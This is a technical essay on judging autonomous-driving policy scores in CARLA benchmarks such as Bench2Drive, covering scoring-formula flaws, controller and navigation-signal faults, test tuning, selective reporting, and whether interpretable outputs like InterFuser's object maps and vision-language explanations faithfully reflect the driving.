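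Scores within Bench2Drive are more comparable, but the policies still differ in their training data. Many earlier policies learned from Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning, while TransFuser++ learned from PDM-Lite. TransFuser++ had about twice the success rate of the next best policy at the time, which Zimmerlin and colleagues attribute partly to the better expert. A comparison of two network designs should therefore use the same training data.

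The test routes have changed too. Version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive has a new set of 220 routes with the same 44 types of scenario. Huang and colleagues give results for three policies on both sets:

| Policy | v0.0.3 | v0.0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 89.68 | 84.32 |
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 86.55 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.21 | 86.52 |

AutoMoT leads by more than four points on the old routes but comes last on the new ones. Some figures come from other groups' runs, so part of the change may be noise. Even so, a lead of a few points on one set of routes may not carry over to another. The version number can also refer to training data, since Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2DriveZoo V0.0.4* offers policies trained on a dataset with the same version number.

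The 97.71 in the history table appears to be the highest Bench2Drive score published by November 2026, above PDM-Lite's 97.02. It belongs to ROSE-Drive, which leaves AutoMoT's network unchanged and adds coded skills for tasks such as merging and passing obstacles, plus a small vision-language model that helps select them. The score therefore doesn't measure an end-to-end policy alone. Huang and colleagues used AI coding agents to revise the skills after studying drives on some of the benchmark's test routes, and the published score includes those routes.

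The results on version 0.0.4 are more informative about new roads. Before any revision on that version's routes, the system scored 95.1, compared with AutoMoT's 84.3, and after revision it scored 97.66. On Longest6, whose routes were kept out of the revision process, the final system scored 52.

Public rankings do not reliably show the current best result. In June 2026, the list on the benchmark's own page, *Bench2Drive*, ranked AlignDrive first with 89.07 but omitted TransFuser v6, which had scored six points higher half a year earlier.

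### What to report beside the mean

An assessor should first ask for a count of each type of infraction and the distance driven. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, chart eight kinds of event per 100 kilometres, including collisions with pedestrians, collisions with vehicles and red-light violations. Separate counts distinguish the policy that hits 22 pedestrians from the one that gets stuck on 22 routes. The distance should be what the car actually covered. TransFuser v6 completed only about 40% of the Town13 routes on average, so dividing its collisions by the planned distance would make it look more than twice as safe as it was.

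Counts by scenario type also help, but Bench2Drive has only five routes for each type, which is too few to distinguish a policy that succeeds on four from one that succeeds on all five.

A single "±" often mixes several sources of variation. Scores differ between training seeds and also between runs of the same policy. Nguyen and colleagues tested each of their three networks only once, so their spread combines both effects. For the version with an 82.1% success rate, the spread is 3.6 percentage points, or about eight routes. Testing each network several times would show how much of this comes from training.

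The number of repetitions needed depends on the driver. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues repeated one hard-braking route three times with two expert drivers. PDM-Lite drove at exactly the same speeds each time, while Think2Drive's speed varied with an average standard deviation of 3 metres per second. On Leaderboard 2.0, Zimmerlin and colleagues saw the scores of identical submissions differ by more than one point, when only 1.3 points separated first place from second.

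The choice of routes adds uncertainty that repeating the runs cannot remove. If the 220 Bench2Drive routes were a random sample of similar routes, a success rate of 82% would have a 95% confidence interval of about five points either way. They were not chosen at random, so the interval is only a rough guide to how the policy would do on other similar routes.

Near the top of the scale, these uncertainties are larger than most reported improvements. *MOVER* (2026) tests an addition to BridgeDrive, a policy built on TransFuser v6's perception network. Across three training seeds, the new version averaged 96.52 and a control version averaged 95.92. The new version scored higher with every seed, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.47 to 1.67 points, so the addition may have made no difference. BridgeDrive's published average was 96.34, but the unmodified policy scored 95.35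 in a single run for *MOVER*. If that run had been the only baseline, the addition would have appeared to gain more than a point.

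## Checking whether the score reflects the driving

Repeating a test often enough averages out random variation between runs, but not a fault in the test itself, which affects every run in the same way. Researchers have found faults in how the CARLA benchmarks calculate scores, in the software between the policy and the car, and in the navigation signal. Overlap between training and test roads can also inflate a score. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. A developer can examine a scoring rule with pencil and paper, but may need to train a new network to measure the effect of familiar roads.

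### When stopping scores higher than finishing

Under the rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a car can sometimes raise its driving score by parking, because each infraction multiplies the score down while route completion only adds up. Suppose a policy commits one type of infraction, with penalty factor $p$, at an even rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre on a route of $L$ kilometres. If it stops after $x$ kilometres, it scores

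$$S(x) = 100\,\frac{x}{L}\,p^{\lambda x}$$

The relative change in the score with each further kilometre is

$$\frac{S'(x)}{S(x)} = \frac{1}{x} - \lambda\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The term $1/x$ is the gain from covering more of the route, and it shrinks as the car drives further. Driving from kilometre 1 to kilometre 2 doubles the route completion, but driving from kilometre 10 to kilometre 11 adds only a tenth. The loss from infractions stays the same, so the score peaks where the gain and loss are equal, at $x = 1/(\lambda \ln(1/p))$.

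A policy that hits a vehicle every two kilometres ($\lambda = 0.5$, $p = 0.6$) on a 12.39-kilometre Town13 route gets its highest score, 11.6 points, by stopping at 3.9 kilometres. If it finishes the route, it gets 4.2. Stopping early still scores higher if the collisions are spaced randomly instead of evenly. The best stopping point then moves to 5 kilometres, with an expected score of 14.8 against 8.4 for finishing.

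Zimmerlin and colleagues applied this reasoning to their own policy. They estimated that each kilometre multiplied TransFuser++'s infraction score by 0.43, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 kilometres. In practice, they made the car stop after 1.5 kilometres. On the Town13 routes, stopping early raised the driving score of the version that had not trained there from 1.08 to 3.73, even though route completion fell from 50% to 11% and the policy was no better at driving. On a route of about 10 kilometres, finishing scores higher than stopping early only if the policy hits fewer than about one vehicle every five kilometres.

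Zimmerlin and colleagues list entries for the secret Leaderboard 2.0 routes, none of which completed more than 18.1% of the distance. They infer that all the good entries stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". But low completion doesn't prove that an entry stopped on purpose, because a car that gets stuck also completes little of the route.

### The 2025 change to the formula

In its announcement of Leaderboard 2.1, CARLA blamed the "exponential nature" of the infraction score for early stopping and promised a linear score that would make the strategy useless. The formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* is actually a reciprocal:

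$$\text{infraction score} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

$n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The coefficient $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. One pedestrian collision still halves the score, but repeated infractions lower it much less than before. Ten vehicle collisions give an infraction score of 0.125, compared with 0.006 under the old rules.

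The same policy with one vehicle collision every two kilometres now does better by finishing:

| Rules | Stops at 3.9 km | Finishes 12.39 km |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 |

If the infraction rate is constant, the new score rises with every kilometre, but slowly after the first two, which earn the policy half of its 18.7 points. But hazards aren't spread evenly, and stopping can still raise the expected score when a difficult one lies ahead. Suppose a car has covered 90% of a route without an infraction and has a one-in-three chance of hitting a pedestrian in the last stretch. It scores 90 if it stops and 83 on average if it continues. CARLA's change therefore removes the general incentive to stop early, but some situations still reward it.

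Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which calculates the penalty from infractions per kilometre and multiplies it by route completion. With that formula, and harsher penalties to keep the scores in a similar range, the version that kept driving scored 2.12 and the one that stopped early scored 1.30.

Early stopping is not a plausible explanation for TransFuser v6's score of 95 on Bench2Drive. The benchmark uses the old formula, which multiplies route completion by an infraction penalty. A car that stops halfway scores 50, less than the 60 it would get for hitting one vehicle and finishing. Stopping early would raise the score only for a policy that hit about two vehicles on every route, and the routes are only about 150 metres long.

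An assessor should still recalculate the score from the infraction log. Both of CARLA's rule pages show the same sample log, in which a single red-light violation results in an infraction score of 0.8. But the version 2.0 formula gives 0.70 for that violation, and the version 2.1 formula gives 0.71. The sample may be out of date.

### Comfort points for standing still

Bench2Drive scores comfort separately from driving, so a fault in the comfort score can't explain a high driving score. But the comfort score does show how a measure can lose its meaning when programmers move it to another simulator. The original measure, from nuPlan, compares six quantities, including sideways acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and yaw rate (how quickly the car turns), with limits derived from human driving. Bench2Drive cuts each drive into one-second pieces and reports the share of pieces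 in which all six quantities stay within the limits.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several errors in the code. It is written for ten measurements per second, but CARLA records twenty. It compares degrees with limits in radians, so a gentle turn of one degree per second counts as 57 degrees per second. It also uses the yaw rate in place of the yaw acceleration and smooths the data over too short a period. As a result, a moving car almost always fails, while a stationary car stays within every limit and has each second counted as comfortable.

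Across eight driving systems, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. UniAD and VAD, which stood still for nearly half the time, had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores. Fixing the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stationary car still earned points. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 pieces of equal length instead of equal time, and the correlation fell to 0.06. They designed the new score to remove this dependence, so the low correlation confirms that the change worked but doesn't show that the score reflects what passengers feel.

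The fault had also made good driving look uncomfortable. With the old measure, the correlation between comfort and driving score was −0.73, which made it seem that a policy had to drive harshly to score well. With the corrected measure it was −0.42, which can't be distinguished from zero with only eight systems. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no sign of a trade-off after accounting for speed, though they note that their sample is too small to rule out a weak one. TransFuser v6 came seventh of the eight on the corrected measure, with 29.20 out of 100. SparseDriveV2, which drives at about the same speed, scored 50.28.

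### Steering by the test software

The software around the policy may do some of the driving. UniAD and VAD predict waypoints, and Bench2Drive's default controller turns them into steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that this controller calculates two steering angles, one from the policy's waypoints, towards a point about four metres ahead, and one towards the route's target point. It uses the target-point angle whenever it is smaller or the tracking error is large. The rule was meant to steady the car on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it replaced the policy's steering in more than half the frames.

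The controller can help or harm a policy. If a faulty plan leads towards the kerb, the controller steers the car back along the route, which hides the compounding error that closed-loop tests are meant to reveal. If the plan swerves around an obstacle, the controller may use the shallower angle instead and steer the car into the obstacle.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the replacement off and tested both policies on Dev10, ten Bench2Drive routes for use during development. They then also corrected the target points, which had a separate fault described below. For comparison, they ran a program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the target point.

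| Driver | Default software | Steering replacement off | Target points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

The constant-speed program never brakes, yet it scored within five points of two of the field's best-known policies. This is partly because the scoring rule gives 60 points to a car that hits one vehicle and still reaches its destination. The program completed two of the ten routes without a counted infraction, compared with three each for UniAD and VAD under the default software.

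Ten routes are a small sample, but they are enough to show that UniAD depended on the controller. Its average score fell by almost 34 points, or about 337 points across the ten routes. A single route can lose at most 100 points, so at least four routes must have got worse. The later gains of six or seven points are weaker evidence, because one lucky route could account for either.

The effect also seems smaller on the full benchmark of 220 routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues list published scores for the default software of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD 46.18. UniAD lost about eight points, compared with 27 on Dev10, although the default and corrected scores come from different groups' runs. The corrections still reversed the order of the two policies, so a ranking of systems with similar scores may depend on which of them use the default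 controller.

TransFuser v6 does not use steering replacement, so the technique cannot have contributed to the score of 94.47 that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues got when they reran the released network.

### Target points unlike those in training

The second fault in the navigation signal concerns where the target points lie. A CARLA route starts as a sparse list of positions, and the software adds points between them until there is one about every metre. Each point has a command, such as "turn right". At each step, the policy receives one point, its command, or both.

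In the training data for UniAD and VAD, the target point typically lay 4.94 metres ahead of the car and moved smoothly along the road. In the test, the software thinned out the line before choosing a point, so the target point jumped ahead by tens of metres at a time. For UniAD, it was a median of 64.6 metres from the car and lay behind the car in 13.7% of frames. The median for VAD was 16.6 metres.

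The commands changed at different places too. In one example from Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, the car receives "turn right" too early and starts to turn, then receives "straight" at the junction, when its heading and the road both suit a right turn. The training data contain no such combination, and steering between the two directions could be dangerous.

The correction keeps the full line and always selects the first point more than 4.06 metres ahead. This distance came from the training data and was fixed before the test, so it was not tuned to raise the score. The correction brought the median close to the training value for both policies. But for VAD, the share of frames with the point behind the car rose from 0.6% to 12.7%, because in those frames the car had left its intended path.

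Nobody has published this check for TransFuser v6. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not compare its training and test signals. Its developers let the car move on to its next target point slightly earlier in the test than in training, and an assessor can't tell from the score whether the policy copes well with that difference.

### Using the target point to stay in lane

Some policies use the target point for more than navigation. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* compares two trained versions of TransFuser. One received target points, which lie in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. The other received only commands such as "turn right", which contain no information about where the lane is.

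In towns where neither version had trained, the version with target points completed 84% of the route distance and never strayed more than 30 metres from the route. The version with commands completed 56% and strayed that far 0.86 times per kilometre. The researchers then deliberately steered cars out of their lane. Policies with target points planned a path to the nearest point, which brought them back into the lane. In one test, the version with commands got stuck on the pavement.

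The expert always drives through the target points, so the network can learn to steer toward them without learning to find the lane in the camera image. This works when the next point is close, but when it lies beyond a bend, the policy may cut across the opposing lane to reach it. It may do this even when the network has the information to do better. In one such case, TransFuser's map of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path didn't follow the map.

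The driving score barely reflects this dependence. In a second, camera-only policy called AIM, target points raised route completion from 50% to 86%, but the driving score was 26 with them and 27 without, because the extra distance gave the car more opportunities for infractions. An assessor who saw only the driving score would rate the two versions about equally, although the one without target points followed routes poorly.

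Better designs reduce the problem. The original TransFuser averaged its features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded much of the information about where things were. Researchers replaced this step with one that preserved positions, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a camera shifted to the side and rotated, with the path labels adjusted to match, reduced the rate to 0.10. But the researchers warn that their policies still rely on target points to recover, and that real maps and positioning may be less accurate than CARLA's. A safety claim for such a policy therefore has to cover the map and the positioning system as well as the network.

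### Training in the test towns

The same research includes a rare measurement of how much familiar roads help. TransFuser++ scored 70 in two towns after training without data from them, and 90 after training with it. Training on the towns closed most of the gap between the policy and its expert, which scored 94, and cut vehicle collisions from 0.63 to 0.18 per kilometre.

Part of the gain may come from having more data, since the full training set was about a third larger. The extra data is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because tripling the data in an earlier experiment with the same policy raised the score by only six points.

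Bench2Drive's rules allow such training, so TransFuser v6's score of 95 is legitimate. The score supports a claim about driving in towns the policy was trained on, and that claim might be enough for a service that operates in one thoroughly recorded district.

### Adjusting a policy to the test

Developers can also end up tuning a policy to the test itself. They see a score, change a setting and run the same routes again, and after enough rounds the settings suit those routes in particular. TransFuser++, for instance, brakes fully when its predicted probability that it should stop passes a threshold. This threshold was 50% on one benchmark and 33% on Longest6, where traffic is denser. The choice changed the score by at most three points in tests on the first benchmark, but a policy has many such settings. In TransFuser v6, the tuned settings include the distance at which the car moves on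 to its next target point.

A benchmark's omissions matter as much. Longest6 originally had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, and Perception PlanT's developers, who worked with that benchmark, gave its planner no information about them. The policy scored 58 on Longest6. On routes that penalised ignoring stop signs, it ignored 1.87 per kilometre and scored 37. The routes differed in other ways, so stop signs may not explain the whole drop, but the Longest6 score alone would not have revealed that the planner lacked information about them.

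Secret test routes make this kind of tuning harder, but not impossible. CARLA allows each team 20 submissions a month. If a team submitted the same policy 20 times and its scores varied with a standard deviation of one point, we would expect its best score to be almost two points above the average.

### Selective reporting

Choosing among training seeds can have a larger effect. The version of TransFuser with target points averaged 39 across three separately trained networks, with a standard deviation of nine points. If scores vary that much, a developer who trains three networks and publishes only the best can expect to gain seven or eight points over the average without improving the method. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (Klingner, 2022) also studies random seeds and non-determinism in CARLA to judge which reported improvements are significant.

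It is hard to prove selective reporting from outside, and a failure to reproduce a result has other possible causes. Around April 2023, the Tübingen researchers submitted other groups' published software to Leaderboard 1.0:

| Policy | Reported score | Score with published software |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 76 | 34 |
| TCP | 70 | 48 |
| LAV | 62 | 25 |
| TransFuser | 61 | 55 |

They had to retrain TCP and TransFuser, but used the released networks for InterFuser and LAV. LAV's software ran out of memory partway through the test, and the leaderboard gave the remaining routes zero points without reporting an error, so its score of 25 is a poor measure of its driving. The researchers considered the differences for InterFuser and TCP too large to be ordinary variation. The released software may have differed from what the teams originally submitted. Whatever the cause, an assessor who received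 InterFuser's public version would have no basis for applying the published score of 76 to it.

### What public benchmarks do well

Outsiders found these faults because they could inspect the tests. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues read Bench2Drive's code, downloaded the released networks and ran them again. Their new comfort measure needs only recorded motion data, so other developers who kept their logs can correct old results without repeating the drives. CARLA changed its scoring formula after participants learned to exploit the old one. A company's private simulator could contain the same mistakes for years, and no one outside the company would be able to find them.

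Keeping test routes secret also creates problems. The Tübingen researchers found that none of the public tests reliably predicted results on CARLA's secret routes. Two versions of TransFuser++ performed similarly on the public routes but differed by nine points on the secret ones, and the researchers couldn't investigate why. A submission took up to four weeks, including the wait for a server, while they could run a similar amount of simulation on their own computers in three to six hours.

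Large differences in score can also remain after correction. After both fixes to the navigation signal, UniAD and VAD still scored only 38 and 46, while TransFuser v6 scored 94.47. Nobody has corrected TransFuser v6 for a possible target-point mismatch, but the correction would have to lower its score by almost 50 points to erase its lead. The rerun also came within a point of the 95.2 that its developers published, which suggests that the released network is as good as the one they described. Small differences are much less reliable, because a controller setting or a choice of seed can change a score by well over three points.

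### Checks an assessor can run

Most of these checks need only the policy, the simulator and the logs:

- Calculate the driving score from the log as if every route had ended after 10% of its length, then 20%, and so on. If the score peaks before the end, the scoring rule favours stopping, and infractions per kilometre are a better basis for comparison.
- Run a constant-speed program without sensors on exactly the same routes as the policy, with the same target points. The published 48.57 covers only ten routes, so it can't simply be subtracted from a score on all 220. The choice of baseline matters too: AD-MLP, a network that plans without camera images, scored only 18.05 on Bench2Drive, and comparison with it alone would make almost any policy look capable.
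- Blank the policy's cameras and LiDAR in turn. If the score hardly changes, the policy is getting by on the remaining inputs.
- Record both the steering that the policy's plan calls for and the steering that the car receives. Investigate every stretch where they differ, and repeat the test with any replacement switched off.
- Compare the distance to the target point in training and in the test. Then move the points half a metre to one side. A car that moves over with them is taking its position in the lane from the navigation signal and not from the road.
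- Have someone outside the development team write new routes, in a town that the policy has not trained in, after the developers have fixed the software and all its settings. Agree on the number of networks and runs beforehand, and report every one of them, including crashes of the software.

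## Interpretable sensor fusion as evidence about the policy

Even a valid driving score doesn't explain why a car hit a cyclist. Some policies output clues alongside the plan, such as a map of nearby vehicles or a sentence giving the reason for a manoeuvre. Developers call such policies interpretable, but these outputs don't necessarily show how the policy arrived at its plan. InterFuser, the camera and LiDAR policy that led CARLA's leaderboard in June 2022, is a good test case because *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes its design in detail and analyses its failures.

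### Combining cameras and LiDAR

A camera shows whether a traffic light is red but doesn't directly measure distance, while LiDAR measures distance but not the light's colour. A forward camera also misses a pedestrian who steps off the kerb beside the car. A policy therefore needs several sensors and has to relate their data, because a red light in one image affects what a car in another will do.

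The simplest method, concatenation, stacks the images as if they were extra colour channels of one picture. The network then processes the top-left corner of the left image together with the top-left corner of the right image, although they show opposite sides of the street.

TransFuser exchanges information between its camera and LiDAR networks at several depths. Shao and colleagues object that such pairwise exchanges are hard to extend to more sensors. They also object that TransFuser uses a single front image, but only its 2021 version does.

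InterFuser condenses each view with a separate network before exchanging information between views. One transformer then processes all the results together, so an extra camera only lengthens the transformer's input.

Shao and colleagues compared fusion methods on Town05 Long, ten routes of one to two kilometres in a CARLA town that the benchmark reserves for testing. InterFuser's driving score was 51.6 ± 3.4, compared with 21.5 ± 7.6 for a version with concatenated images and 46.8 ± 6.6 for a version whose transformer could not relate one view to another. Shao and colleagues present this last version as an implementation of TransFuser's approach, but it still combined everything in one stage, so its score is not evidence about whether InterFuser's design beats TransFuser's. The five-point difference is also smaller than the last version's spread.

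### From four images to a plan

InterFuser has three cameras, one facing forward and two turned 60 degrees to the left and right. The software shrinks their images before the network processes them, which can reduce a distant traffic light to a few pixels, so it also crops a fourth image, the focus view, from the centre of the front image at full resolution. Objects in the focus view are about 2.3 times as wide, in pixels, as in the shrunken front image. The software places the LiDAR points in an overhead grid that covers 28 metres ahead and 14 metres to each side.

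A convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects local patterns such as edges and shapes, turns each view into a much coarser grid of features. The front image becomes 7 by 7 cells and the other three images 4 by 4 cells each. Every cell then becomes a token, a list of 256 numbers. A transformer has no built-in notion of order, so the software adds two codes to each token:

$$v_i^{(x,y)} = z_i^{(x,y)} + s_i + e^{(x,y)}$$

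Here $z_i^{(x,y)}$ holds the features of cell $(x,y)$ in view $i$, $s_i$ is a learned code for the sensor, and $e^{(x,y)}$ is a fixed code for the position. Removing the codes lowered the driving score less than one might expect, to 48.6 ± 4.7.

The tokens pass through the encoder's six layers. In each layer, the network updates every token with information from all the others, in proportions called attention weights, which it computes separately for each scene. After the encoder, the token for a junction can contain information about the light above it.

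The decoder then extracts the outputs with 411 queries, learned lists of numbers that each collect information from the encoded tokens. Ten queries are for waypoints, 400 for the object density map and one for traffic rules. A small recurrent network turns the waypoint queries and the position of the next goal into ten waypoints. The traffic-rule query yields the state of the traffic light, whether a stop sign lies ahead and whether the car is in a junction.

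The object density map is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each one metre square, that covers 20 metres ahead of the car and 10 metres to each side, but nothing behind it. Each cell has seven values: the probability that it contains an object, two values for the object's offset from the cell's centre, and four for the object's size, heading and speed. At InterFuser's top speed of 6.5 metres per second, the map reaches about three seconds ahead. At 50 kilometres per hour it would reach less than a second and a half, which limits the operational design domain it could serve.

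Under a separate rule, a cell counts as an object if its probability is above 0.9, or if it is between 0.5 and 0.9 and higher than in the surrounding cells. The second criterion is for objects whose position is uncertain, because their probability spreads over several cells and may not reach 0.9 in any of them. Accepting every cell above 0.5 could count one such object several times.

### Training the outputs together

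Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

$$E = 0.4\,E_{\text{path}} + 0.4\,E_{\text{map}} + 1.0\,E_{\text{traffic}}$$

The path error $E_{\text{path}}$ is the distance between the predicted waypoints and the expert's. The traffic error $E_{\text{traffic}}$ covers the traffic light, the stop sign and the junction.

The map error $E_{\text{map}}$ compares the map with the true positions of objects in the simulator. Most cells are empty, so a plain average would give a low error even to a map with no objects. If 4 of the 400 cells are occupied, such a map has an average error of only 1%. Shao and colleagues therefore average the errors over empty and occupied cells separately and then take the mean of the two, which raises this map's error to 50%.

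None of the three terms compares the waypoints with the map. If a network places a parked van correctly on the map but plans a path straight through the van, the loss penalises the path for its distance from the expert's path, just as it would if the map were blank.

### The contribution of each sensor

Shao and colleagues also trained versions of InterFuser with fewer inputs and tested them on Town05 Long.

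| Inputs | Driving score | Route completion | Red-light violations per km | Times blocked per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 40.3 ± 4.3 | 99.9% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Front camera, LiDAR | 47.2 ± 0.9 | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three cameras | 43.0 ± 5.4 | 98.0% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Three cameras, focus view | 46.4 ± 3.1 | 97.1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Three cameras, LiDAR | 49.2 ± 0.7 | 89.6% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
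| All inputs | 51.6 ± 3.4 | 88.9% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Going from the front camera alone to all inputs gained 11 points, which is well outside either spread. Most of the gains from single steps are not well outside the spreads. For example, adding the side cameras to the front camera gained 2.7 points, with spreads of about five.

The focus view has the clearest specific effect. It cut red-light violations per kilometre from 0.12 to 0.04 without LiDAR, a 67% reduction, and from 0.10 to 0.02 with LiDAR, an 80% reduction. Shao and colleagues mistakenly give the 80% figure for the first comparison. The evidence is stronger because violations fell in both comparisons, and the mechanism is plausible because the view is designed to enlarge distant lights.

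The extra inputs also made the car get stuck more often. Route completion fell by 11 percentage points, and the driving score rose only because infractions fell further.

The absolute rates are less trustworthy than the comparisons. If the front-camera version's only infractions were the collisions and red-light violations in the full table, CARLA's usual penalty factors would give it an infraction score of about 0.78 on a two-kilometre route, but the table lists 0.40. For the version with all inputs, the calculated score is 0.91 and the listed score is 0.59. Stop-sign violations, which the table omits, may explain some of the gap, or the rates may be in a different unit. In either case, a safety claim should not rely on the figure of 0.02 red-light violations per kilometre.

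Elsewhere in the same paper, InterFuser's driving score on Town05 Long is 68.31 ± 1.86, with 94.97% route completion. Shao and colleagues don't explain why this is almost 17 points higher than the 51.6. The most likely reason is the staged hazards. They say pedestrians and bicycles emerging from hidden places are very common in the sensor tests, and a caption elsewhere refers to "Town05 Long with adversarial events", which suggests that there was also a version without them. The comparison with older policies that produced the 68.31, in which TransFuser scored 33.15, may have used that easier version. But their general description of the benchmark mentions adversarial events without distinguishing two versions, so this is a guess. The 51.6 is therefore comparable only with the other sensor tests, and the 68.31 only with the older policies' scores.

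### One map, two relations to the driving

The waypoints and the map come from parallel queries. The decoder lets these queries exchange information, so the waypoints may draw on the same features as the map, but they are not computed from the finished map. Deleting a parked van from the map after the network had run would not change the waypoints.

InterFuser's safety controller uses the objects on the map to set the car's speed, and makes an emergency stop if the traffic-rule output indicates a light that isn't green. Deleting the van from the map could therefore make the car drive faster. The map is a cause of the car's slowing for an object on it, but when the car steers around the same object, the map shows only that the network had enough information to locate it.

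One example of that gap is the TransFuser test in which the road map was accurate but the planned path cut across it. From a correct map and a bad path, an engineer can at least infer that better object detection alone is unlikely to fix the path.

Attention maps, which display attention weights as a heat map over the camera images, need the same caution. Shao and colleagues show that map queries for the area on the left of the car draw mostly on the left-hand camera. This is a useful check that the network has learned which camera covers which area, but it covers only the map queries, not the waypoints. The encoder also mixes information from all the other views into the left-hand image's tokens before the queries draw on them, so a bright patch on the heat map doesn't establish that the pixels underneath affected the output.

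### Testing accuracy, faithfulness and diagnostic value

"Interpretable" can refer to three properties that need separate tests.

The map is accurate if it matches the scene. In a simulator, an assessor can compare every object on the map with the true list, count missed and phantom objects, and measure errors in position and speed. The assessor should split these results by distance and object type, because a missed pedestrian eight metres ahead matters more than a misplaced van at the edge of the grid. Shao and colleagues publish driving results but no accuracy figures for the map.

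Describing a scene accurately does not guarantee good driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested general vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, on questions about traffic scenes and then on driving in a simulator. Neither Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters nor InternVL3.5 with 2 billion could drive usefully. Qwen3-VL scored higher on the questions (45.1 against 39.3) but slightly lower on driving (0.90 against 1.22).

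An output is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the driving. The map and the path may agree simply because both depend on the same image, so the assessor has to change something to test faithfulness. The assessor can remove a single object from the scene, keep everything else identical, and check whether both the map and the path respond. The assessor can also alter the map, or the features inside the network from which the map is computed, and check whether the driving changes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) builds tests of this kind for models that also produce text. It sorts the visible objects into those that affect the car's behaviour and those that are merely conspicuous, then checks the model's answers and its planned path under changes to the scene.

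An output has diagnostic value if it helps an engineer find and repair faults. It can do this without being faithful. Engineers can test diagnostic value directly by making the repair that the output indicates and counting failures again on new routes.

### InterFuser's failures

Shao and colleagues attribute 45% of InterFuser's failures to missed objects such as vehicles and bicycles, 15% to inaccurate detections (for example, a wrong speed or heading), and 15% to misread traffic lights. They don't break down the remaining 25% or give the number of failures.

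The breakdown helps engineers set priorities. If a policy with these proportions fails 20 times in 100 kilometres, nine failures come from missed objects, three from inaccurate detections, three from traffic lights and five from unidentified causes. Detecting every object would remove at most nine failures, while recognising traffic lights perfectly would remove three, so an engineer should start with detection.

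The map then helps an engineer narrow down the repair; without it, they would know only that the car had hit a cyclist. If the missed cyclists had probabilities of 0.4, lowering the 0.5 threshold might recover them, but it would also produce more phantom objects and more unnecessary braking in a policy that already gets stuck. If their probabilities were near zero, the network needs different training data or a better sensor.

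Attributing a failure to a map error is more convincing for some failures than others. The controller can't slow the car for an object that is absent from the map, so a missed object directly ahead is a credible cause of a collision. But if the car drifted into the opposite lane, a map error at the same moment may be a coincidence.

None of this puts an upper limit on how often the policy fails. The percentages are shares of an unknown number of failures over an unknown distance, so they would be the same for a policy that crashed ten times as often. They also come from CARLA's scenarios. The map has no output for a hole in the road or a flooded underpass, so failures caused by these hazards would be counted in the unexplained quarter, or would be missing from the results if the routes contained no such hazards.

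### Newer planners with readable scene outputs

Later planners still use readable intermediate results but introduce them at a different point. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentWorld, which gives a vision-language model a fixed set of special tokens, one for each road user that might be nearby. During training, a small extra network reads each token's internal state and predicts the road user's type, three-dimensional position and future path. Training uses the errors in these predictions to update the whole model. The model then learns to refer to the tokens in a short explanation, such as "road user 3 is crossing, so the car should slow down."

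This design brings the scene description closer to the plan than InterFuser's does, because the model generates the plan after the tokens and the explanation. But the car does not need the small network after training. An assessor who wants to compare a token with the actual cyclist has to reattach that network and check that it still works, since further training has changed the states it was built to read.

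Wang, Tang and colleagues also found that some earlier driving models of this family lost little planning accuracy without camera images, which resembles the result for VAD on nuScenes. A vivid predicted scene may therefore have little connection to the plan produced alongside it.

### Reasons in words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates text about the scene and outputs a driving path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, produce one sentence that links a cause to a manoeuvre, and a separate part of the network then generates the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns of post-hoc rationalisation, in which the text is coherent but has no causal link to the driving.

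The text these models generate is not always accurate. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in CARLA scenarios with one hazard each. When ORION, which was trained in CARLA, mentioned a traffic light that was red and less than ten metres away, it gave the right colour only 54% of the time. Alpamayo 1.5 was right 87% of the time, although it had never trained there.

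Agreement between text and path varies even more. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which a model's text included a move to the left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155, or 46%, which is consistent with chance. The measure may understate Alpamayo's agreement, because a car that moves right around a lorry and then returns to its lane can end on either side. Still, the typical endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart.

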